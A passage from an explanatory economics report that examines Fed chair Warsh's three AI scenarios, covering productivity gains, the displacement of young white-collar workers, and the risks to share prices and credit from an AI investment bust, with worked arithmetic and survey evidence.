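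The estimates differ widely because researchers disagree about the inputs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.53 or 0.66 percent over a decade, according to the survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). The same survey lists a 2024 estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Both estimates predate the models and the level of use of 2026, since Acemoglu circulated his paper in 2024 and published it in 2025.

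*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used newer evidence from experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different strengths, and extrapolated the trend as models improve. It multiplied the share of tasks (19.9 percent) by the average productivity gain on them (175.1 percent) and the labor share (57 percent), which gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

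This is too high even if all three inputs are right. The theorem uses the cost saving, not the productivity gain. Someone who gets 175 percent more done per hour needs about 36 percent as much time for each task, so the saving is 64 percent. Using 64 percent in the formula lowers the gain to about 7 percent.

| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.53 or 0.66 percent | 0.05 to 0.07 points |
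| Aghion and Bunel | about 7 to 14 percent | 0.68 to 1.3 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, as published | 20 percent | 1.8 points |
| The same inputs, with a 64 percent saving | 7 percent | 0.7 points |

With the same task and labor shares, Acemoglu's higher figure would require an average saving of only about 6 percent, including tasks for which firms never use AI. He thought firms could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks within ten years, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, and that the measured savings came mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. The second point is somewhat weaker now that models have taken on harder work. The first depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, and adoption has been slower than progress in the technology. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers rarely estimate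 directly how the gains change as AI spreads to more tasks and firms.

A survey of economists suggests that knowing more about AI's abilities would resolve little of the disagreement about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists how slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 would affect the economy. The economists' median forecasts for productivity growth by 2050 were about 2, 3 and 4 percent a year, respectively, and they gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Money and Banking reported that disagreement about AI's abilities explained only a tiny part of the variation in their forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, while disagreement about how those abilities would affect the economy explained about 50 times as much.

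### Whether faster growth could last

A task-based gain raises the level of output once, so a gain of 7 percent over ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. Baily, Byrne and colleagues write that generative AI should raise the level of productivity, and that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level.

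Warsh's claim that AI could "supercharge idea generation" is stronger, because new ideas are what raise productivity year after year. The usual way to analyze it is a model that Paul Romer, Charles Jones and other economists developed in the 1990s. One version is:

growth rate of A = δ × R / A^β

A is multifactor productivity, R is research effort and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easier discoveries run out. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* uses an estimate of 3.1 for β across the whole economy.

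Suppose productivity is growing by 1 percent a year and AI suddenly doubles research effort, which afterwards grows at its old pace. Productivity growth jumps to 2 percent, then declines as ideas get harder to find. It is still about 1.6 percent after ten years but eventually returns to 1 percent, leaving productivity about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. This is only a level effect, although for a decade or more it would be hard to tell from permanently faster growth. In a scenario that covers only a few years, the difference might not show at all.

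For growth to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing faster. With β at 3.1, each extra percentage point of lasting productivity growth requires research effort to grow by an extra 3.1 percent a year. The number of human researchers is unlikely to grow that fast for long, but AI might make up the difference if models keep getting better or cheaper. Warsh seems to have had something like this in mind at Jackson Hole when he spoke of "a kind of hyper–Moore's law" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

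Growth is much faster in some versions of the model. If AI automates research as well as production, better technology can produce better AI researchers, which improve the technology again. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can accelerate without limit, even if some research tasks slow the others, provided that automation advances fast enough. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, some economists expected GDP to grow by more than 10 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which is far faster than in Warsh's scenario.

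There is good evidence that AI is speeding up parts of research. Carollo and colleagues cited the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, along with the use of AlphaFold to study proteins and coding tools to do AI research. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), US executives reported gains that appeared to come mainly from innovation and demand, and less from cutting costs. The measured gains, however, were smaller than the ones executives perceived. Task-based estimates leave out gains from new products because they count only savings on work that people already do.

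None of this evidence measures research effort across the economy, which is what matters in the model. If AI doubled the speed of work in fields that make up a tenth of all research, total effort would rise by 10 percent and productivity would eventually rise by only about 3 percent. The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reported that Warsh similarly made his claim conditional on whether "idea generation broadens".

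### Who would get the gains

Faster productivity growth allows pay to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will. The usual measure of how income is split is the labor share, the percentage of the value of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. If the labor share stays constant, pay rises as fast as productivity, as long as the prices workers pay rise no faster than the prices of what they produce.

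A fairly small fall in the labor share can cancel workers' gains from a large rise in productivity. In the earlier example, faster productivity growth leaves output per hour 10 percent higher after ten years. If the labor share fell over the same period from 52.7 percent, its level in the third quarter of 2026, to 47.8 percent, workers would get none of the extra output.

The labor share has been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest since records began in 1947. The first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.9 percent, another record low, and the third-quarter figure was lower still. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, but hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent. On these figures,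 workers gained a little and owners gained much more, which most people would not call "shared broadly".

AI does not explain most of this. The labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labor costs per unit. In the second quarter, according to the Bureau's August figures, prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent and labor costs per unit at 1.3 percent, while productivity grew by only 1.4 percent. The labor share fell that quarter mainly because of inflation. In the third quarter, productivity jumped and labor costs per unit fell, which looks more like firms keeping productivity gains. Even so, Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that inflation was eroding pay that was otherwise growing, and that productivity gains should let firms pay more in the long run.

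AI's long-run effect on the labor share depends largely on whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarizes the framework of Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes tasks away from workers and so reduces demand for them. Lower costs also let firms expand, which increases demand for work that machines can't do, and new tasks may appear where people have an advantage. If output grows enough, pay can rise even while the labor share falls. Firms that face competition will also pass part of their savings on to customers through lower prices.

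The gains could also be uneven among workers. Experiments reviewed in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* generally found that AI helped less experienced or less skilled workers most, which might narrow pay gaps. But the paper also cites Danish records in which chatbot use had only small effects on earnings and hours, which suggests that doing a task better doesn't automatically lead to better pay.

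The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the labor share to fall several points further by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, with little difference in unemployment. This is a problem for Warsh's first scenario, because the AI progress that would raise growth most would also make the gains harder to share broadly. Sharing them may be easier under moderate progress, but growth would then be slower.

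## The second scenario: growth with displaced workers

In Warsh's displacement scenario, the economy grows faster than its long-run average while unemployment rises. Both can happen at once because more productive firms can increase output without adding staff. If hours per worker stay the same, then roughly:

change in the unemployment rate ≈ labor force growth + productivity growth − output growth

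Suppose, to use invented figures, that the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) grows by 0.5 percent a year and AI raises productivity growth to 3.5 percent. Output must then grow by 4 percent to keep unemployment from rising. If it grows by 3 percent, still well above the average of about 2 percent over the past two decades, unemployment rises by about one percentage point in a year.

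Somebody has to buy the extra output, and people who have lost their jobs usually spend less. The scenario therefore depends on spending by the owners of capital, workers whose pay AI has raised, and firms that are still investing.

AI displaces workers when a firm uses it to do tasks the firm used to pay them for. It complements them when it makes their work more valuable, so that the firm wants more of that work. The same tool can do either. Suppose AI lets translators finish twice as many pages a day, and their firm cuts its prices. If customers then order 50 percent more pages, the firm needs a quarter fewer translators, but if they order three times as many pages, it needs 50 percent more translators.

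### Job loss, job finding and frictions

Displaced workers add to unemployment only until they find another job or stop looking. Economists often describe this with two monthly rates. The job-loss rate, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed, and the job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work. The unemployment rate, u, is steady when the two flows are equal:

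s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s / (s + f)

| Job loss per month (s) | Job finding per month (f) | Average search | Steady unemployment (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 percent | 25 percent | 4 months | 3.8 percent |
| 1.3 percent | 25 percent | 4 months | 4.9 percent |
| 1.0 percent | 20 percent | 5 months | 4.8 percent |
| 1.3 percent | 20 percent | 5 months | 6.1 percent |

Fairly small changes in both rates raise unemployment by more than half. At the rates in the last row, unemployment moves halfway to its new level in about three months and over 90 percent of the way within a year.

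Frictions lower the job-finding rate. A laid-off bookkeeper can't become a nurse without training and a license. The available jobs may be in another state, and moving may mean selling a house or asking a partner to give up a job. Even a well-matched worker and employer need time to find each other.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimated that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Spread evenly over a decade, that would be 1.1 million people a year. If they took an average of four months to find work, about 370,000 of them would be unemployed at any time, or 0.2 percent of a labor force of about 170 million. If they took an average of twenty months, about 1.8 million would be unemployed, or 1.1 percent. The same number of lost jobs can therefore be a minor problem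 or a serious one, depending on how long people search.

The McKinsey researchers gave reasons to expect long job searches. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require credentials or certifications. They also expected most of the decline to be in lower-paid work, such as office support, retail and transport. Their total covers automation and other long-run trends as well as AI, so it overstates displacement by AI alone.

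A column in The Washington Times (2026) put unemployment at 4.3 percent in February and reported that a quarter of the unemployed had been searching for more than six months. If all unemployed people had the same chance of finding a job each month, these figures would imply that about 21 percent of them found work each month and about 0.9 percent of workers lost their jobs. The calculation is rough because some people find work much faster than others. But it fits Cook's May speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026), which described low new claims for unemployment insurance and little hiring. In an economy like this, AI could harm workers for some time without causing many layoffs.

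### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its records to compare employment across age groups and across occupations with different exposure to generative AI. After controlling for events that affect a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since the technology came into wide use. The declines were mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, not in those where it mostly assists people.

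The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extends the data to June 2026. By then, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. If jobs for young people in less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, to invent a figure, their jobs in exposed occupations would have fallen by about 11 percent. Young workers in exposed occupations are also a small group. If they held 2 percent of all US jobs, another invented figure, the missing jobs would be about 0.4 percent of the total. A large effect on these workers is therefore compatible with a stable national unemployment rate.

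It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Controlling for firm-level events rules out that exposed workers simply worked for struggling firms. But firms may have hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped, and the controls would miss this because it affects one kind of worker within a firm. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected to the findings as soon as they appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, which is partial evidence against the overhiring explanation because a correction to old overhiring should fade.

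In a June research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates of the ADP comparison, summarized two studies by other researchers who reached different conclusions. Johnston and Makridis, using US data through 2024, found that sectors with more exposure to AI had added jobs. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Tucker compared industries within states and found that the exposed ones hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But some of those declines may have begun earlier, since few firms could have reorganized their hiring around a chatbot within weeks.

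The investment firm iCapital reported that Yale's Budget Lab had found "no discernible disruption" in the labor market 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. That evidence ends in about August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. A study of the whole labor market could also easily miss a change confined to one age group in some occupations.

iCapital also cited a Wells Fargo estimate that replacing just 1 percent of workers would use roughly all the computing capacity expected worldwide by the end of 2026. If this is right, AI can't yet displace people at the pace in the last row of the table, where the additional job losses come to about 3.6 percent of workers a year. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each job needs, however, and that amount changes quickly. Firms can also cut staff because AI speeds up the remaining employees, which may take much less computing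 than replacing a person outright.

Some employers attribute layoffs to AI. Reuters' *Fed races to adapt to AI promises and pitfalls for jobs, inflation* (2026) reported that the technology firm Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, 40 percent of its workforce, because "something has changed" in how it uses labor. This is one company's own account, and executives may rather credit AI than admit that they hired too many people. But Cook cited a 2025 Fed survey in which the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs. In May she still saw no conclusive evidence that AI was causing job losses ahead of job gains.

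### The missing white-collar jobs

A week after Warsh's speech, two research groups published a larger estimate, which Irwin and Brown (2026) described in *1m+ missing jobs*. The groups were the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, co-founded by Gina Raimondo, who had spoken at the San Francisco conference. They calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs. There were about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

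White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Those lost jobs make up just under half of the white-collar shortfall, and the rest is growth that did not happen. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers. In the flow formula, their account corresponds to a lower job-finding rate with little change in job loss.

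The size of the shortfall depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for example because the population is aging, the whole shortfall disappears. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms were making much use of the technology, but a year after the Fed started raising interest rates sharply. The researchers named higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

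Their data on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy the share barely changed. The fall is modest, since if entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of postings, an 8 percent drop would leave them at 18.4 percent. But it occurred in the industries where an effect of AI should appear first, and it agrees with the payroll data on young workers. Neither source rules out another change that affected beginners in the same industries.

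The missing jobs don't translate directly into unemployment. If all 1.5 million people were looking for work, they would make up nearly 1 percent of the labor force. But some have surely taken other jobs, and others may have stayed in education, in which case the official unemployment rate doesn't count them. In its listing of the report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute says AI is also "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them".

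The researchers worried that young people would lose the chance to gain experience if AI took over routine entry-level tasks. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, MIT economist David Autor raised a related concern, telling young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence". If AI widens differences in skill, as the word "disequalizer" suggests, employers have less reason to hire beginners. A widening gap would contrast with the experiments in which AI helped less experienced workers most, although those measured performance on single tasks and not learning over a career.

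### The comparison with the "China shock"

Economists at the San Francisco conference told Warsh that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The term refers to the loss of US manufacturing jobs as imports from China grew, especially after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

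Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published the central study, *The China Syndrome*, in 2013. They divided the country into 722 local labor markets and estimated how much new Chinese competition each one faced, based on its existing industries. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points. In the affected places, unemployment and disability claims rose and wages fell, but few people moved away. In 2016 the three economists and two others estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including losses at suppliers and local businesses.

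Some workers did much worse than others. A 2014 study by the same three economists and Jae Song followed individual earnings from 1992 to 2007. High earners in exposed industries usually moved to other employers with little loss, while low earners often moved to another manufacturer that Chinese imports then hit as well. Later work by Autor and his colleagues found that employment in many of the affected places recovered after 2010, but the new jobs went largely to young people and immigrants rather than to the former factory workers.

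Nick Bloom, who sat on Warsh's panel, had studied the same episode. In *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), he and three co-authors found that places with well-educated workforces replaced many of the lost factory jobs with service jobs, often inside the same firms, while much of the Midwest and the South did not. This suggests that office workers would adjust better than factory workers did, because they tend to be well educated and to live near many employers.

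The comparison is most useful as a warning that national averages can hide local damage. US unemployment averaged only 4.6 percent in 2006 and 2007, after Chinese imports had severely damaged particular towns for years. If AI displaced a similar number of people, the unemployment rate, the figure the Fed watches most closely, might again look healthy. The shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is already comparable in size to the China shock, though AI is unlikely to have caused all of it.

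The comparison is weaker in other ways. Chinese competition closed factories and put established workers out of their jobs, whereas the evidence on AI so far is mostly about young people whom firms don't hire. Young people have more time to retrain and fewer ties to a place. But AI could be worse in that it could affect many occupations at once. Imports put pressure on a limited set of goods, so a factory worker could look for an office job, while a junior programmer who turns to accounting or customer service may find AI there too. Much also depends on how fast firms adopt AI, since people can adapt to a slow change partly by choosing different careers.

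The two shocks may also overlap. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, warned that China's dominance in manufacturing and the rise of AI could together create massive new economic imbalances. In the United States, displaced office workers could then find fewer factory jobs to move into.

### Whether lower interest rates would help

When unemployment rises, the Fed normally cuts its interest rate to encourage spending. This works well when weak spending caused the unemployment, but badly when the unemployment is structural, meaning that the people looking for work don't fit the available jobs. If the unemployed are mostly junior office workers and the vacancies are for nurses and electricians, more spending mainly raises the pay of nurses and electricians, which in turn raises prices.

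Governor Lisa Cook made this argument in February in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026). She said that in a productivity boom a rise in unemployment "may not indicate increased slack" (more unused capacity). Interest-rate policy might then be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policy might work better because they could be more targeted. Reuters reported in March that other Fed officials also said higher unemployment might be a normal part of the transition, with displaced workers taking longer to find new jobs.

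Cook's claim about such unemployment was conditional, and she said monetary policy still had a role. In her May speech she was prepared to lower rates if the labor market got worse, although she thought the greater risk was inflation, then an estimated 3.8 percent.

A standard simplification shows what the Fed risks:

change in inflation per year ≈ κ × (sustainable unemployment − actual unemployment)

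Here κ measures how strongly inflation responds to a tight labor market. Suppose κ is 0.2 and AI has raised the sustainable unemployment rate from 4.3 to 5.8 percent without the Fed noticing. If the Fed cuts rates until unemployment is back at 4.3 percent, inflation rises by 0.3 percentage points a year as long as unemployment stays there. Suppose instead the sustainable rate is still 4.3 percent but the Fed believes it has risen to 5.8 percent. If the Fed lets unemployment stay at 5.8 percent, about 2.5 million people are out of work unnecessarily.

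Warsh's description doesn't settle whether cutting interest rates would be the right response. He said unemployment could rise above the level consistent with full employment. Taken literally, that describes slack, which lower interest rates should reduce. But he attributed the rise partly to labor market frictions, and lasting frictions raise that level. He may have meant that unemployment would exceed today's estimate of it. In that case, the scenario is compatible with Cook's argument, and a rate cut could be the wrong response.

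The history of the China shock gives Cook some support. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo found in 2016 that the housing boom of the early 2000s had hidden much of the damage from the decline of manufacturing, because construction employed many people who would otherwise have been out of work. Those jobs disappeared when the boom ended, so strong demand had only postponed the problem.

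The years after the 2008 financial crisis are evidence on the other side. In August 2010, when unemployment was 9.5 percent, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that much of it reflected a mismatch between workers and jobs that monetary policy couldn't fix, though he later changed his mind. By late 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent, and inflation was still around or below the Fed's target. Most of the unemployment that had looked structural turned out to be due to a shortage of spending. Economists could repeat the mistake with AI, especially because a productivity boom can itself keep spending below what the economy can produce for several years, as in the FRB/US simulation.

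There is also a case for keeping demand strong even when some unemployment is structural. Employers who can't find qualified people may train unqualified ones or drop unnecessary requirements, and people who find work quickly don't lose skills during a long search. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues that full employment should be the priority in responding to AI, ahead of cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to labor unions, considers AI unlikely to threaten jobs or wages directly and argues that workers' living standards depend much more on restoring their economic power, especially in the labor market.

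Sperling mainly proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains, rather than interest rates, to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This spending would create openings directly, although many would still require training and credentials. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted programs over sweeping ones because AI's effects on workers will be uneven. Both approaches depend on Congress or the states, and the Fed can set only one interest rate for the whole country.

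## The third scenario: AI disappoints and the economy slows

In Warsh's third scenario, investment is heavy and share prices rise, then the market falls and the economy slows. The economy later recovers, but without the productivity gains.

The chain may have begun by early December 2026. On 1 December the Barclays analyst Venu Krishna wrote that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had entered a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak. The market value of "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out computing power for AI, had dropped 51 percent since late September, according to 金融界's *AI交易急转！巴克莱：2026年至今已融资4620亿美元* (2026) ("The AI Trade Turns Sharply"). Corrections often pass without an economic slowdown, so the later links in the chain matter more.

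### From lower expectations to lower share prices

A share is a claim on future profits, and its price can fall a long way before profits do. A standard simplification is:

share price = next year's payout / (required return − expected growth of payouts)

Suppose investors require a return of 8 percent a year from a share and expect its payouts to grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely. The share is then worth 33 times next year's payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter. If they also get nervous and require 9 percent, it is worth 20 times, a fall of 40 percent from the original value.

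Warsh didn't say what form the disappointment would take. AI models might stop improving, or firms might find few profitable uses for them. AI might also prove very useful but earn its owners little. At Jackson Hole, Warsh asked whether the price of older models' tokens would fall to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more. Cheap tokens would hurt AI companies' shareholders and help everyone who uses AI, so share prices could crash while productivity rose.

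### The wealth effect

People spend less when their shares lose value, even if they never planned to sell them. Economists call this the wealth effect:

cut in yearly spending = value of shares held × percentage fall × cut in spending per dollar lost

US households owned roughly $60 trillion of shares in the second half of 2025, including those held through funds and pensions, according to the Fed's Financial Accounts, a quarterly record of what each part of the economy owns and owes. A 30 percent fall in share prices would cost them $18 trillion. If they cut yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $540 billion, or about 1.7 percent of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

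The three-cent figure comes from *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), in which Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared US counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. When the market rose, jobs and pay in local businesses grew more in counties where residents owned more. The difference implied that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each dollar their shares gain. Other estimates are higher or lower, so the table shows the cut in spending, as a share of GDP, for different values of this figure and different sizes of the fall.

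| Fall in share prices | 2 cents per dollar | 3 cents per dollar | 5 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.7 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.7 percent |

Share prices have moved a good deal since 2025. If they fall 30 percent and spending drops by three cents for each dollar of wealth lost, every $10 trillion difference in holdings changes the result by about 0.3 percentage points of GDP.

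The calculation assumes that prices stay down, since households would hardly adjust their spending to a fall that reversed within months. It also assumes that households had already raised their spending in line with the boom. If many hadn't yet started to spend their recent gains, losing those gains would matter less. Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, which reduces the damage to US output.

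Further rounds of lost spending would make the damage worse. A restaurant that loses customers cuts its staff's hours, and the staff then spend less too. The table counts only the first round, which helps explain why it gives 1.1 percent for a 20 percent fall, while the Fed staff's 1999 scenario gave about 2 percent.

The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. Most people would therefore feel a crash mainly through their jobs, because businesses that serve the wealthy would need fewer workers.

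### Falling investment and tighter credit

Companies would also build fewer data centers. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned around $650 billion of capital spending worldwide for the year. If the AI buildout within the United States is of similar size, about 2 percent of GDP, and falls by half, spending drops by 1 percent of GDP. But many of the chips and servers come from abroad. If half of the canceled spending would have been on imports, US output falls by only 0.5 percent.

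That and a 30 percent fall in share prices would together reduce GDP by about 2.2 percent. Under Okun's law, a rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for every 1 percent that output falls below its normal path. The unemployment rate would therefore rise from 4.1 percent, the figure Warsh gave in August, to about 5.2 percent, and nearly 2 million more people would be out of work. That would be a mild recession or close to one. The estimate leaves out the effects of credit and any cut in interest rates.

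Credit could make the slowdown much worse. When lenders fear losses, they charge more or stop lending, including to firms that have nothing to do with AI. Economists measure this with the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays to borrow compared with the government. In August Warsh described spreads as near the low end of their historical range. By December, according to Krishna's note, the spread on ten-year bonds from Oracle, a software and cloud company, had risen from just over 2 percentage points to almost 3.7 in about two months. On a new $10 billion bond, that increase adds about $170 million of interest a year. Microsoft's spread had barely widened, so investors were still distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers.

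In the Fed's 2026 stress test, share prices fall 58 percent and unemployment rises 5.5 points. The same arithmetic, applied to that fall in share prices and the same halving of AI investment, gives a rise of about 2 points. The rise in the test is larger because the test adds a property crash and a flight from risk. The depth of a recession therefore depends heavily on credit and confidence, and falling share prices alone are unlikely to cause one as deep as the test's.

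### How much of the economy depended on AI in late 2026

Business investment in equipment and intangibles, such as software and research, grew by about 9 percent in the year to Warsh's August speech. If AI accounted for a little over half of that, as he thought likely for this year's growth, all other investment added less than 4.5 points. Investment growth would therefore drop by about half if AI spending merely stopped growing.

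A lot of construction was still to come. Cook said in May, according to Axios, that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data center plans. But an announcement isn't a binding contract, and companies can cancel a planned data center much more easily than a half-built one.

Share prices were high by most measures. The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November judged that valuations were near the top of their historical range in most markets, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the extra return investors could expect from shares compared with safe bonds was near the low end of its historical range. Such a small reward for risk leaves investors with less protection if profits disappoint. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raised the same concern, stating that current valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations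 for AI-related firms".

AI companies' revenues were large and unevenly spread. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. OpenAI took in a reported $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. In December Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing".

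Anthropic's revenue is harder to establish. Warsh's figure of more than $100 billion in annualized token sales covered "the two leading labs", presumably Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI accounted for no more than $50 billion of that, Anthropic accounted for at least $50 billion. But Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Warsh's combined figure may also use this broader definition.

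Data centers provide about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or roughly $430 billion at an annual rate. That is more than four times the two labs' token sales. The comparison is rough because the chips last for several years and also do other work, such as selecting advertisements, but Nvidia's customers are clearly buying many chips for demand that hasn't appeared yet.

### Who financed the data centers

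*Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that in February, staff were more concerned about share prices than about technology companies' debt. By November the Fed had added a section on data center borrowing to its stability report. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described that section in detail. Borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It made up about 31 percent of this year's bond issues by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

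The Bank of England estimated a much lower share. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expected the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies. The two figures are compatible because the Fed counted more kinds of AI borrower and left financial companies out of the total.

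Much of the risk is in commitments that don't appear as debt. The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started yet. They also had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer must pay for a minimum amount even if it doesn't use it. The Fed cautioned against adding these sums to the companies' debt of around $800 billion, because they are the most the companies could have to pay, spread over many years and not discounted to today's value.

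These arrangements let a weak borrower use a strong company's credit. A small developer can borrow to build a data center because a large company has promised to rent it. Chip designers also guarantee the future value of their chips. Suppose a lender finances $1 billion of chips and the designer guarantees that they will be worth at least $400 million in three years. If AI demand collapses and the chips sell for only $150 million, the designer owes $250 million at a time when its own sales are falling.

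High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) hold the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg. Some of these lenders were already under strain. Yicai reported that prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals and investors were taking out more money than they put in. Hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. If such investors lose money on AI, they may have to sell other assets to repay their lenders, which would push down the prices of those assets too.

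The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the buildout, but the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) noted. Exposure is the amount at stake, and a bank would lose all of it only if every borrower failed and had nothing left to seize.

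Barr worried that nobody could see where the losses would fall. In a speech in Milan on the day of Warsh's conference, he warned that the lack of transparency "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". A fund manager who can't tell which lenders have bad AI loans may avoid all of them. Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman had made a similar point six days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* also argued that the financial risks of AI investment go beyond a temporary mispricing of shares.

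Market participants had become more worried about AI too. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87 percent of 23 contacts named it as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. The sample is tiny, and some contacts had AI-powered cyberattacks in mind, so the 87 percent shouldn't be read as the share expecting a crash.

### The case against a bubble

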